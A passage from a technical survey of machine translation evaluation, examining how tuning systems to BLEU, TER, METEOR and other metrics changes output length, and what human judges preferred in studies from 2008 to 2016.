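| Task | Correction | BLEU | METEOR | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-English | None | 30.0 | 32.4 | 0.94 |
| | Word reward | 29.4 | 32.8 | 1.03 |
| | Length normalization | 30.7 | 32.8 | 0.97 |
| English-French | None | 25.8 | 47.8 | 1.03 |
| | Word reward | 25.5 | 48.3 | 1.05 |
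| | Length normalization | 25.4 | 48.4 | 1.06 |

In translation from French, the word reward lowered BLEU and raised METEOR. Murray and Chiang attribute such differences to BLEU's slight bias towards short output. The reward may also have made the output too long, since normalization reached the same METEOR score with output six percentage points shorter.

In translation into French, the uncorrected output was already 3% too long, so it did not need lengthening. Both corrections made it longer still, yet METEOR rose by about half a point, which a developer who looked only at METEOR would have recorded as an improvement.

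Murray and Chiang also found that the best value of the reward γ was different for each system and beam size. With a beam size of 50, varying γ between 0 and 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 5 points for German-English. Two systems with different rewards can therefore differ by several BLEU points for reasons unrelated to how well they translate.

### Telling a repair from length gaming

Changing the output length can have the same effect on BLEU whether it repairs a fault that matters to readers or only games the metric. An empty translation of a Russian sentence is obviously such a fault, but a translation that is 3% shorter than the reference may simply be concise. Before crediting a length control with better translations, a developer should compare the systems at equal length, by a second metric and by human judgement.

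To compare an older system with a new one at equal length, the developer adjusts the older system's word penalty or reward until its output has the same length ratio as the new system's. If this reproduces the whole gain, the new feature improved the score only by changing the output length. When the lengths cannot be matched, the developer can still examine the brevity penalty and the n-gram precisions separately. *Trivial Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2018) does this for an English-Estonian system that improved from 17.0 to 20.4 BLEU points when its network was first trained to translate from English to Czech. The output became considerably longer, but the n-gram precisions also rose, and removing the original brevity penalty of 0.979 entirely would have added only about 0.4 of the 3.4 points.

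BLEU can miss a difference in quality even when outputs are the same length. *Machine Translation with Unsupervised Length-Constraints* (2020) studies systems that must shorten a text, for example to 80% of the input length. Since every system has to meet the same limit, they all receive the same brevity penalty. The baseline was an ordinary system that applied the limit only during search. In one example, a human would clearly prefer the output of a system built for shortening, yet the baseline got a relatively high BLEU score.

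The total length can also be right when individual sentences are much too long or too short. Murray and Chiang checked for this by plotting the length ratio of every sentence. With either correction, the ratios stayed clustered around 1.0 even at a beam size of 1,000, so the systems had not offset empty translations by making others too long.

Matching lengths has a more basic limitation when the change in length is what fixes the translation. It shows whether anything else improved, but not whether readers needed the missing words. A second metric helps if it is biased against that change in length. TER is a better check than METEOR when a system has added words, because METEOR tolerates surplus words in English, but METEOR is better when a system has removed them.

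Murray and Chiang did not report TER, but their output lengths put a lower bound on it. Output at 31% of the reference length needs at least 69 insertions per 100 reference words, so its TER cannot be below 69%. He and Way's French and English systems, which had BLEU scores between 24 and 33, had TERs between 52% and 63%. If the corrected Russian-English system had a similar TER, the correction would have lowered TER at a beam size of 1,000. The smaller change at a beam size of 10, from 90% to 98% of the reference length, is harder to judge without TER scores.

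The third comparison requires judges who can read the source or a reliable reference, because a fluent translation can omit a clause without seeming incomplete. To test a target-length feature, the developer would tune a system with and without the feature, then adjust a copy of the plain system to match the new length. Judges who don't know which version they are reading would rate all three translations of the same randomly chosen sentences. If they preferred both longer versions to the plain one by the same margin, the extra length would be a real improvement, but a word penalty could have supplied it. If BLEU rose but the judges saw no difference among the three, the practitioners would be right.

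## What human judges say about systems tuned to each metric

From 2010 onwards, several groups tuned one translation system to different metrics and asked people which output was better. Tuning to TER usually shortens output and tuning to METEOR usually lengthens it, so the answers are also relevant to length. But few groups reported how long the translations were, and none had judges compare outputs that differed only in length.

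### Tuning to one metric and scoring by the others

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) ran the broadest of these experiments in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. They used MERT to tune a Chinese-English system to 14 versions of the common metrics and an Arabic-English system to 13. They then scored every tuned system with all the metrics.

The versions included word error rate and TERp, an extension of TER that also matches word stems, synonyms and paraphrases. They also included METEOR with its standard settings, with settings fitted to human rankings (α = 0.95, which favours recall very strongly), and with α lowered to 0.5 so that precision and recall count equally.

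Cer and colleagues gave four reasons why a metric that agrees well with human judges might still be a bad objective for tuning. Tuning might exploit a flaw in the metric, good weights might be hard to find, the weights might fit the tuning sentences too closely, or the metric might be too slow. As an example of an exploitable flaw, they said that BLEU without its brevity penalty would probably lead to "pathologically short translations".

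The table gives some of the scores on new text, with METEOR at its standard settings.

| Task | Tuned to | BLEU | METEOR | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | BLEU | 31.8 | 43.3 | 76.8 |
| | METEOR | 30.0 | 44.7 | 84.7 |
| | METEOR, α = 0.5 | 32.0 | 42.8 | 74.9 |
| | TERp | 28.3 | 38.5 | 71.8 |
| Arabic-English | BLEU | 46.1 | 49.7 | 45.3 |
| | METEOR | 41.2 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| | METEOR, α = 0.5 | 45.0 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
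| | TERp | 45.4 | 47.8 | 43.4 |

In Cer and colleagues' experiments, as in He and Way's, a system did best on the kind of metric used to tune it, and the systems tuned to METEOR and TERp did badly on each other's metrics. Cer and colleagues note that standard METEOR favours longer translations, but they report no output lengths. He and Way's Chinese-English systems were tuned to similar objectives and produced translations of very different lengths, so the lengths probably differed widely in Cer and colleagues' experiments too.

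### What the crowd workers preferred

Cer and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to compare translations of the first 200 sentences of each test set. Each worker saw two translations, with the differences highlighted, and one of the available references, picked at random. The worker chose the translation that was easier to read and better conveyed the reference's meaning. Three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority vote decided the result.

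| Task | Preferred system | Other system | Share preferring it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | METEOR, ranking version | TERp | 60.0% | 0.003 |
| | BLEU | TERp | 57.5% | 0.02 |
| | BLEU | METEOR, ranking version | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| | METEOR, α = 0.5 | METEOR | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| | METEOR | BLEU | 52.5% | 0.26 |
| Arabic | BLEU | METEOR, ranking version | 62.0% | below 0.001 |
| | BLEU | METEOR | 54.5% | 0.11 |
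| | METEOR, α = 0.5 | METEOR | 51.5% | 0.36 |
| | TERp | BLEU | 51.0% | 0.42 |

The workers' preference for BLEU over TERp in Chinese is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The p-values match a one-sided test, which checks only whether the leading system is better. Cer and colleagues also list 25 comparisons, three of which have p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. After a standard correction for the number of comparisons, only the Arabic result against the ranking version of METEOR remains significant.

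MERT's instability is another reason for caution. When Cer and colleagues tuned the Chinese system to TERp five times, the standard deviation of its BLEU score was 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for tuning to BLEU. If the workers saw only one run for each metric, the TERp run may have been unusually bad. A developer who tunes only once takes the same risk, so the instability is also a reason to avoid tuning to TERp.

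Length could explain part of the Chinese result. Tuning to TERp probably shortened the output, and the system that beat the TERp-tuned one by the widest margin was tuned to the version of METEOR that penalizes surplus words least. In Arabic, where the workers had no clear preference between BLEU and TERp, tuning to TERp lowered the BLEU score by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.5 in Chinese, so it may have changed the length less. But the system tuned to that same version of METEOR lost heavily to the BLEU-tuned system in Arabic, so the workers did not simply prefer longer text.

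Lowering α to 0.5 when tuning to METEOR improved TER by 10 points in Chinese and 7 in Arabic, but the workers only slightly preferred the result, and neither preference was significant. If surplus words account for most of the TER difference, TER penalized them much more than the workers did.

### Good judges, poor objectives

Earlier studies had found that TER and TERp agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did. Cer and colleagues conclude that such agreement doesn't guarantee better translations when developers tune a system to the metric.

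One reason is that a system may be unable to make the improvements that a better metric rewards. TER's shifts improve its agreement with people because a moved phrase is not penalized word by word. But the workers showed almost no preference between systems tuned to TERp and systems tuned to word error rate, which has no shifts (51.5% preferred word error rate). Cer and colleagues suggest that their phrase-based systems lacked the features needed to find better word orders.

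They also tried a version of TERp fitted to human judgements. Tuning the Chinese system to it took 393 hours, not counting translation time, compared with 24 for BLEU. Workers preferred the resulting system to the one tuned to ordinary TERp 50.5% of the time.

Another reason is the one that Denkowski and Lavie gave for METEOR: developers fit metrics to finished translations, which mostly have sensible lengths already.

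### Longer output that judges preferred

Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011), in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, found a metric that beat BLEU as a tuning objective. They tuned Joshua, a statistical system, to translate French, Spanish and German into English, and compared BLEU and TER with two versions of TESLA, a metric from their own group.

TESLA matches n-grams of up to three words, accepts synonyms and favours recall over precision. It cuts an n-gram's weight to a tenth for each function word, such as "the" or "of", in the n-gram. TESLA-M is the simpler version, while TESLA-F adds paraphrases and a language model score.

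Twelve judges, four for each language pair, ranked the four outputs for the first 200 test sentences. Unlike Cer and colleagues' workers, they saw the source sentence as well as a reference, and they could declare ties.

| Task | Preferred TESLA-M to BLEU | Preferred BLEU to TESLA-M | Preferred BLEU to TER | Preferred TER to BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-English | 52.1% | 29.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
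| Spanish-English | 50.6% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 22.3% |
| German-English | 36.9% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 18.4% |

Liu and colleagues also reported that, across the three tasks, reference sentences averaged 22 words, BLEU-tuned output 22.4 and TER-tuned output 21.7. Output from the systems tuned to TESLA-M and TESLA-F averaged 26.6 and 26.5 words, about a fifth more than the references.

The judges preferred the output of the system tuned to TESLA-M, although the usual automatic checks suggested padding. By those checks, the output was much too long, its BLEU score was lower than that of the BLEU-tuned system in all three tasks, and its TER was worse by 3 to 7 points. When Liu and colleagues read the output, they found no tendency towards overlong sentences, while the translations from the BLEU- and TER-tuned systems often felt too short. In one example, the BLEU-tuned system wrote "but the expense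 of a debt of the state", where the TESLA-M system wrote "but at the expense of a greater debt of the state".

They conclude that BLEU still favours short output and that its brevity penalty is too weak. Their own figures don't support strengthening that penalty, because over the three tasks combined the BLEU-tuned output was already slightly longer than the references on average, so there was no shortfall to penalize. A penalty for each short sentence might have had some effect. Their other suggestion, adding recall to BLEU, fits the evidence better, because recall rewards a system for supplying missing words even when its output is already long enough.

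The experiment also can't show that the judges preferred TESLA's output because it was longer, since TESLA differs from BLEU in its use of synonyms and its treatment of function words as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that, because TESLA almost ignores function words, the language model was free to determine them and did so well. To isolate the effect of length, they would have needed a BLEU-tuned system with its word penalty adjusted to produce 26.6 words per sentence.

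Some of the small differences reported as significant would be significant only if each judge's opinion counted separately, giving about 800 votes on the same 200 sentences. If each sentence counts only once, TESLA-M's lead over BLEU remains clear in French and Spanish but not in German. The German judges also barely agreed with one another. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10.

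### The 2011 shared task

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) tested the same idea in 2011 with metrics from several groups. WMT11's *Invitation-only Task* (2011) explains that every group received the same Urdu-to-English system and the same tuning data, which had four references per sentence. Each group tuned the system to its own metric with MERT and returned the weights and translations. The organizers planned to collect human judgements through Mechanical Turk.

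TESLA's advantage did not reappear. The official ranking was based on how often each system won or tied against the others. The BLEU-tuned system came first with 79%, and the system tuned to TESLA-F came seventh of eight with 68%. In direct comparisons of the two, judges preferred the BLEU-tuned output 32% of the time and the TESLA-F output 19%, and called the rest ties. When only outright wins were counted, the TESLA-F system rose to second place, but the leading systems were only a few points apart.

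Denkowski and Lavie entered a balanced version of METEOR that had beaten BLEU on automatic scores in their own Urdu-English tests. They described it as "significantly less susceptible to gaming" than the other versions. In the official ranking, it won or tied 76% of its comparisons, and human judges found no improvement over tuning to BLEU. The earlier tests and the official evaluation used different translation systems and different numbers of references.

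*TESLA at WMT 2011* (Dahlmeier, Liu and Ng, 2011) reports output lengths from a preliminary run on 200 sentences set aside from the tuning data. The references averaged 19.8 words. Output from the system tuned to TESLA-F averaged 22.5 words (114% of the reference length), and output from the one tuned to BLEU averaged 18.7 (94%).

In both experiments, tuning to TESLA-F made output nearly a fifth longer than tuning to BLEU. Judges preferred the longer output from French, Spanish and German but not from Urdu, so the number of extra words cannot explain both results. One plausible explanation is that more of the extra words were wrong in the translations from Urdu, which was a harder language for the system. Dahlmeier and colleagues offer two others. They found that the Urdu references were of lower quality, and they had fitted TESLA-F to human rankings from a 2008 evaluation, which may not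 suit Urdu.

High tie rates also limit what the task can show. Judges marked 47% of the comparisons between systems as ties, and the organizers wondered whether people could reliably tell one bad translation from another. The one clear result was that a system tuned to a metric from the University of Sheffield won or tied only 5% of its comparisons. Its output was overlong and faulty, possibly because of a programming error. People do reject overlong output when it is bad enough, though here the other faults in the text may have mattered more than its length.

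### A metric with penalties in both directions

Chen, Kuhn and Larkin (2012), in *PORT*, designed a metric specifically for tuning. It combines precision, recall and a measure of word order, and it penalizes both short and long output sentence by sentence. For short output it uses Chiang and colleagues' strict brevity penalty, SBP. For long output it has a matching redundancy penalty, SRP:

SRP = exp(1 − Σ max(c_i, r_i) / Σ r_i)

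In the earlier example of two 20-word references with outputs of 25 and 15 words, the strict brevity penalty was 0.867. The redundancy penalty counts 45 words against the references' 40 and comes to 0.882. If P is the average n-gram precision and R the average recall, PORT combines them like this:

Qmean = √( ((P × SBP)² + (R × SRP)²) / 2 )

Each penalty offsets the easiest way to raise the measure it multiplies. The brevity penalty multiplies precision, which rises when a system leaves out doubtful words, and the redundancy penalty multiplies recall, which can rise when a system adds words. The final score is a harmonic mean of Qmean and the word-order measure.

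Chen and colleagues had human judges compare the output of systems tuned to PORT and to BLEU in four settings, all translating into English. In 300 comparisons, the judges preferred the PORT-tuned output 136 times and the BLEU-tuned output 98 times, with 66 ties.

| Setting | PORT preferred | BLEU preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, small training set | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| Chinese, large training set | 69 | 46 | 36 |
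| French | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| German | 34 | 17 | 6 |

The judges, who were colleagues outside the project, objected to comparing two bad translations, so Chen and colleagues kept only sentences where at least one output had a good TER. A translation with many missing or extra words rarely has a good TER, so the judges saw few sentences where either system got the length badly wrong. Chen and colleagues also discarded the work of the four judges, out of fourteen, who disagreed most with the others.

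Chen and colleagues give output lengths only for systems tuned to Qmean, which is PORT without its word-order part. In translation from Chinese, these systems produced about 2.5% fewer words than the BLEU-tuned ones but matched almost as many reference words. In translation from German, their output was 4% shorter than the BLEU-tuned output, which was about 1% too long.

If tuning to the full metric had a similar effect, the judges preferred slightly shorter translations from German, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. These small differences in length probably mattered less than word order, which is very different in German and Chinese than in English. The length penalties may have contributed little, since the results were tied when Chen and colleagues tuned to BLEU with the strict brevity penalty instead of the ordinary one.

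### The tuning tasks of 2015 and 2016

WMT held another tuning task in 2015, for translation between Czech and English. *MT Tuning on RED* (Li, Yu and Liu, 2015) describes entries tuned to RED, a metric that compares grammatical dependencies (which word depends on which) as well as word sequences. Human judges ranked the English-Czech entry first of seven and the Czech-English entry sixth of nine.

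Before submitting, Li, Yu and Liu compared tuning to RED with tuning to BLEU on older test sets. Tuning to RED lowered the BLEU score by 0.2 points from English to Czech and by 1.4 points from Czech to English. So BLEU scores slightly understated the value of the objective behind a winning system, but they fell more in the direction where the human judges were also less impressed. Li, Yu and Liu suggest that RED works better with Czech because Czech word order is relatively free.

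They report no lengths. RED favours recall about as strongly as METEOR does, so it might well lengthen output, but the ranks alone can't show whether it did. They also used MIRA instead of MERT, having found that it usually gave better scores. A high rank in such a task therefore reflects the tuning method as well as the metric. The same is true of WMT's 2016 task, which also ranked complete tuning submissions by human judgement.

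### Optimizing BLEU harder

Ordinary tuning can change only a few weights. In *BLEU Is Not the Colour*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann removed that limit by editing translations directly. Their program started from a German-English system's output, tried up to a million random changes to phrases and word order in each document, and kept only those that raised BLEU. Computing BLEU requires a reference translation, so a working system could not do this with new text.

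The average BLEU score rose from 19.4 to 47.8, while the translations became mostly nonsense. For a sentence about a risk factor for several other cancers, the program reproduced the reference exactly, "it is also a risk factor for a number of others .", and then added "cancers" after the full stop. The source mentions cancer but the reference doesn't, so the program probably had to put the word somewhere, and putting it at the end breaks up no matching n-grams.

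Smith and colleagues judged quality by reading the output themselves and did not report lengths. In their examples, scrambled word order is more obvious than extra words.

Neural networks have millions of adjustable weights, so training one on a metric leaves much more room to fit the metric than tuning a statistical system with MERT. Google's researchers tried this in 2016 with the neural system they were preparing for Google Translate. After ordinary training, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to increase the reward its output receives. The reward was the lower of n-gram precision and recall, a sentence-level score related to BLEU.

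For English-French, the extra training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. The average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44, so people saw no improvement. The researchers pointed out that the sample was small and that a gain of 0.8 BLEU points might be too small for people to notice. They also thought BLEU might not match real quality closely enough.

This result resembles length gaming because BLEU rose and the human ratings did not. But they published no length ratios for the two versions, and the reward discourages the simplest kinds of gaming. It is the lower of recall and precision, so it falls if the output is too short, which lowers recall, or padded, which lowers precision. A closer match to the references' wording could explain the rise in BLEU just as well as a change in length.

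### Samples, judges and references

Most of these studies were too small to detect the differences that length gaming would produce. With 200 sentences and Cer and colleagues' one-sided test, a preference has to reach 56.5% to be significant. If readers preferred one system 55% of the time, this test would detect the preference only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five with a two-sided test would require nearly 800 judgements without ties, or about 1,500 pairs at the tie rate of the Urdu task. A result of "no significant difference" in these studies therefore doesn't mean that the translations were equally good.

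Taking the first 200 sentences of a test set makes the sample even less informative, because they come from a small number of documents. A few news stories that happen to suit one system can affect the overall result.

*An Awkward Disparity between BLEU / RIBES Scores and Human Judgements* (Tan, Dehdari and van Genabith, 2015) describes a Korean-Japanese patent translation task in which crowd workers' judgments conflicted with BLEU. The paper's system scored 85.2 BLEU points, and the organizers' baseline scored 69.2. Five crowd workers judged each translation, and the system's losses to the baseline exceeded its wins by nearly 18% of all comparisons.

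The two systems' translations of one sentence differed only in how they wrote the Japanese word for "respectively". The workers preferred the everyday form to the one common in patents, although the patent form matched the reference and raised the sentence's BLEU score from 43 to 64. A patent specialist might have chosen differently. Tan and colleagues do not list length among the causes, and the two systems differed in training data and reordering limits, so the case is better evidence about judges than about tuning.

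The reference can also influence how judges see length. Cer and colleagues' workers saw one reference and no source text, so they could not tell whether a detail missing from the reference was correct or invented, or notice when the reference and a translation omitted the same thing. Judging against one reference therefore probably favours output of about that reference's length, as BLEU does. The preference for TESLA's longer output from French and Spanish is more convincing because Liu and colleagues' judges also saw the source.

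None of these studies provides direct human evidence of length gaming, which would require a metric that improves because of a change in length and judges who see no improvement. The closest is Cer and colleagues' Chinese-English comparison, in which tuning to TERp improved TER by 5 points but judges preferred the BLEU-tuned output. Without the word counts, poor word choice or an unlucky tuning run could also explain that result.

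## Experiments with combined objectives

From about 2008, several groups tuned their systems to BLEU and TER together. In principle, each metric should discourage the length gaming that the other allows. TER tends to favour short output, which BLEU penalises. Adding useless words to short output can raise its BLEU score but never improves its TER score. The published lengths and scores show that combining the metrics only partly prevented length gaming.

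### TER minus BLEU

The usual combined objective is half the difference between the two scores, both given as percentages:

objective = (TER − BLEU) / 2

A lower (TER − BLEU)/2 score is better, because TER counts errors and a higher BLEU score makes the difference smaller. A system with a TER of 60 and a BLEU score of 30 gets 15. A perfect translation gets −50, and an empty one gets 50 when there is a single reference.

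Halving TER − BLEU or adding a constant to it doesn't change which weights tuning selects. Mauser, Hasan and Ney (2008), in *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization*, minimized TER + (100 − BLEU), which ranks systems in the same order as TER − BLEU.

To use this objective, a minimum error rate training program only has to store each candidate's number of edits along with the counts it already keeps for BLEU. Servan and Schwenk (2011), in *Optimising Multiple Metrics with MERT*, report that the standard TER program could take up to a minute to count the edits on a large tuning set. They wrote one that was about ten times faster and added it to Moses, with an option to tune to any weighted sum of metrics.

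Equal weights don't give the two metrics equal influence. What matters is how much each score changes from one setting to another. In He and Way's Chinese-English experiment, the system tuned to TER beat the one tuned to BLEU by 6.1 points on TER and lost by only 1.6 on BLEU. Its combined score was therefore better, 22.5 against 24.8, although its output was missing almost a quarter of the expected words. To reverse that order, BLEU would have to count nearly four times as much as TER. (He and Way also give a higher BLEU score for the BLEU-tuned system, 20.7 instead of 20.1. With that figure, BLEU would have to count almost three times as much.)

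### Extra words under the combined objective

In the earlier 1,000-word example, adding 100 useless words to a 900-word output raised BLEU by about 0.2 points and TER by 0 to 10 points. The combined objective therefore changes by between −0.1, a tiny improvement, and +4.9, a large deterioration. Padding improves the objective only if nearly all of the 100 words fill gaps, because two surplus words are enough to make it worse.

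Whether adding a useless word increases the number of edits depends on where the word is added. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat sat on the". Adding "table" at the end leaves the number of edits at one, because substituting "mat" for "table" replaces inserting "mat". If the output is "the cat sat on mat", adding "table" at the end raises the number from one to two, because the missing word, "the", belongs before "mat".

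TER therefore fails to penalize padding mainly where a sentence breaks off early or where the system has translated a passage badly and too briefly. Padding there also does little to lower BLEU's precisions, so the two metrics share some weaknesses.

The same arithmetic gives a rule for doubtful words. As before, let a be the chance that a word is right, b the chance that it is surplus, and m its average match rate relative to the rest of the output, which earlier formulas wrote as mean(q_n/p_n). With BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1 and the output close to the reference length, adding the word improves the combined objective under these conditions:

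Output slightly too short: a − b > −BLEU × m

Output long enough: a − b > BLEU × (1 − m)

Under TER alone, the threshold is zero in both cases. The table shows the combined objective's thresholds, in percentage points, for a word that matches half as often as the others.

| System's BLEU score | Output slightly too short | Output long enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −6 | +6 |
| 30 | −15 | +15 |
| 46 | −23 | +23 |

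If a word has a 20% chance of being right and a 30% chance of being surplus, TER alone favours leaving it out. When the output is slightly too short, the combined objective favours keeping the word if the system's BLEU score is 30, but leaving it out if the score is 12.

The difference arises because an extra word changes BLEU in proportion to the current score, while each edit adds the same amount to TER. BLEU therefore protects least against short output in weak systems, which also have the most doubtful words.

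### Programmes graded by HTER

Developers did not give length as their main reason for combining the metrics. Many of them worked in GALE, a five-year programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2005 to translate Arabic and Chinese text and speech into English. GALE's official measure was HTER, the version of TER that compares the output with a human editor's correction of it.

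Language Log's *HTER* (2008) describes the grading, in which the editors worked only in English and compared the output with a reference. In the post's example, turning the output into the editor's version took two deletions, six insertions and two shifts. Dividing those ten edits by 34 words gives an HTER of 29.4%. The editor kept "factory" where the reference had "plant", so HTER didn't count the word as an error, but TER would have.

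This difference matters for length because dropping a correct word that differs from the reference does not worsen a system's TER score, but it usually adds an edit under HTER. HTER counts no edit if the system keeps the word.

The newswire targets were demanding, requiring 90% of the translated material to reach an HTER of 20% or better from Arabic and 25% or better from Chinese. The teams couldn't tune to HTER directly, because every new set of weights would have needed new human editing. TER was the obvious automatic substitute. Snover and colleagues had found that TER with one reference agreed with human judgements as well as BLEU did with four, and that HTER agreed better still.

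At BBN, Rosti (2007) reported experiments merging the output of six translation systems. Because HTER was GALE's target metric, "it was found important to improve both" TER and BLEU. This explains why BBN watched both metrics, but doesn't show that it tuned to their difference. Rosti, Matsoukas and Schwartz (2007) described a tuning method that could optimize TER, BLEU or METEOR. Rosti, Zhang and colleagues (2010) tuned directly to BLEU for a public evaluation, as described in *BBN System Description for WMT10 System Combination Task*.

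Clearer evidence comes from IBM, whose GALE team was called Rosetta. Zhao and Chen (2009), in *A Simplex Armijo Downhill Algorithm for Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation Decoding Parameters*, tuned a Chinese-English system to (TER − BLEU)/2 and reported the same measure on test data, as the GALE evaluations did. They chose this combination because they found it gave "more reliable solutions on unseen test data". However, they called the improvement marginal, and their test results compare only search methods, not objectives.

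The results also depended on the search method. Ordinary minimum error rate training reached a combined score of 6.88 on the test set, while Zhao and Chen's method reached 5.89, though the difference was not statistically significant. They noticed that the ordinary method barely moved from its starting weights whenever the objective included TER, and suspected that TER's approximate count of shifts was the cause. A disappointing result from a combined objective may therefore be partly due to a failure of the search.

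In *The University of Maryland Statistical Machine Translation System for the Fourth Workshop*, Dyer, Setiawan and colleagues (2009) also used the combination outside GALE's own evaluations, for a public evaluation in which people ranked the translations. They knew of no work showing that the combination predicted such rankings better than either metric alone. They justified using it by citing a personal communication from Yaser Al-Onaizan of IBM, who reported that "it correlates well with the human evaluation metric HTER".

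Even if that is true, it is evidence about scoring translations, and tuning can weaken such a correlation. Al-Onaizan's observation also concerned HTER, while the evaluation used rankings.

Dyer and colleagues used the combined objective again when choosing the final translations. Their program took the 500 best candidates for each sentence, treated each in turn as a possible reference, and chose the candidate with the lowest expected value of the objective. This improved both BLEU and TER by 0.4 points when translating from German and by 0.2 points when translating from Hungarian.

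Overall, their additions to the system raised BLEU by 1.8 points in both languages and lowered TER by 1.3. The combined score improved at every step, including two where one metric got slightly worse. But they did not compare these results with those from tuning to BLEU alone, so the gains are evidence for the additions but not for the combined objective.

### Output length under combined objectives

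Mauser and colleagues did choose the combination partly because of length. They had tuned a Chinese-English system at RWTH Aachen to several metrics and noticed that the metrics preferred very different sentence lengths, so they also tried the sum of the two error rates. These are their results on a 2005 test set with four references:

| Tuned to | BLEU | TER | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|
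| BLEU | 35.9 | 56.7 | 31.8 words |
| TER | 34.6 | 55.7 | 29.2 words |
| Both | 35.4 | 55.8 | 30.2 words |

The combination kept most of the improvement in TER and recovered more than half of the loss in BLEU. Its output was 5% shorter than the BLEU-tuned system's, while the output of the system tuned to TER alone was 8% shorter. Mauser and colleagues recommended it as "a reasonable all-round criterion". They don't give the references' length, so it isn't clear which system's output came closest to it.

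Leusch, Matusov and Ney (2009), also at Aachen, tuned to 2·BLEU − TER in *The RWTH System Combination System for WMT 2009*, citing Mauser and colleagues' experience with the equal-weight sum. They also tuned a word penalty.

He and Way thought the weights in such sums were arbitrary. They tested the plain sum and an alternative that needs no weights, in which the program tunes to BLEU but accepts a new setting only if TER on the tuning set does not get worse. The table gives their test results.

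| Task | Objective | BLEU | TER | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-French | BLEU plus TER | 24.8 | 59.1 | 92% |
| | BLEU, with TER as a constraint | 25.1 | 61.8 | 99% |
| French-English | BLEU plus TER | 32.0 | 51.2 | 96% |
| | BLEU, with TER as a constraint | 33.9 | 51.4 | 101% |
| Chinese-English | BLEU plus TER | 20.5 | 65.2 | 90% |
| | BLEU, with TER as a constraint | 19.4 | 71.8 | 106% |

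He and Way conclude that combining metrics brings the length ratio much closer to 1. For BLEU plus TER, this is true only in comparison with tuning to TER alone. Tuning to BLEU alone kept the output within 2% of the reference length in all three tasks, and adding TER made it too short.

In the Chinese-English task, the combined score barely reflects how short the output is. The system tuned to the sum scored 22.4 and the one tuned to TER scored 22.5, although their outputs were 10% and 23% too short. A small change in the weights or the test data could have reversed their order.

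Compared with ordinary BLEU tuning, the constraint raised BLEU by 0.8 and 1.1 points in the two French tasks. In the Chinese-English task, it lowered BLEU by 0.6 points and made TER more than 2 points worse. TER could get worse because the constraint applied only to the tuning set, and only from one step to the next.

The French gains are a little puzzling, because forbidding some settings cannot improve the best BLEU score available on the tuning set. The constraint may have kept the search from stopping at a poor point, or led to weights that worked better on new text. Each objective was tuned only once, so chance could also have contributed.

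Another experiment added METEOR, which favours long output, to BLEU and TER. In the Chinese-English task, tuning to METEOR alone had produced output at 121% of the reference length and tuning to TER alone 77%, while tuning to the sum of all three metrics produced 96%. From French to English, the three-way sum produced 97%, but its BLEU score was 1.8 points lower than with BLEU tuning. Combining metrics with opposite length biases can bring the total length close to the reference while making the choice of words worse.

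### Results from Arabic, Chinese and French

Cer and colleagues included TER minus BLEU among their objectives and scored the resulting systems with several metrics.

| Task | Tuned to | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic-English | BLEU | 46.1 | 45.3 | 49.7 |
| | TER | 45.6 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| | Both | 46.4 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| Chinese-English | BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| | TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
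| | Both | 31.4 | 73.0 | 41.5 |

In Arabic, the combination beat BLEU tuning on both metrics. The gain of 0.3 BLEU points is no larger than the usual variation between tuning runs, but the gain of 1.3 on TER is more substantial. In Chinese, the combination improved TER by 3.8 points and lowered BLEU by 0.4.

METEOR fell in both languages, and more in Chinese. Shorter output could explain this, because METEOR's standard settings favour recall. But Cer and colleagues did not publish output lengths, and their human judges did not compare any system tuned to a combination of metrics. It is therefore unclear whether the trade-off in Chinese was worthwhile or mostly reflected missing words.

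Servan and Schwenk tested the combination on a strong French-English system and on Arabic-English systems built for GALE. These are some of their test results:

| Test text | Tuned to | BLEU | TER | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news | BLEU | 30.2 | 51.6 | 10.7 |
| | TER | 29.4 | 50.6 | 10.6 |
| | Both | 30.4 | 51.4 | 10.5 |
| Arabic web text | BLEU | 39.3 | 61.9 | 11.3 |
| | TER | 39.2 | 61.4 | 11.1 |
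| | Both | 39.5 | 61.7 | 11.1 |
| Arabic speech | BLEU | 33.9 | 58.0 | 12.0 |
| | TER | 33.4 | 56.3 | 11.5 |
| | Both | 34.1 | 57.2 | 11.5 |

In all three cases, tuning to both metrics improved both scores compared with tuning to BLEU alone. The gains were small except for TER on speech, and each row comes from one tuning run. On the Arabic texts, tuning to TER alone gave about as good a combined score as tuning to both. Servan and Schwenk finished the French system too late for the official human evaluation and regretted not learning whether people would have noticed the difference.

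They also varied the weights, counting BLEU from one to five times as much as TER. On Arabic speech, tuning to the equal-weight combination gave a TER 0.9 points better than tuning to BLEU. The advantage was 0.8 points when BLEU counted double and disappeared when it counted triple or more. The other texts showed no clear pattern. In He and Way's Chinese-English task, BLEU had to count three or four times as much as TER to stop TER from shortening the output. Where BLEU needs that much weight, TER may have little influence on anything else.

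On the Arabic news tuning set, the TER-tuned system unexpectedly had a BLEU score half a point higher than the BLEU-tuned one, as well as a better TER. Servan and Schwenk ruled out the brevity penalty as an explanation because it was 1.0 in every run. Length could still have played a part, because a penalty of 1.0 means only that the output was long enough, and they report no length ratios. If the output was too long, tuning to TER could have raised BLEU by removing surplus words.

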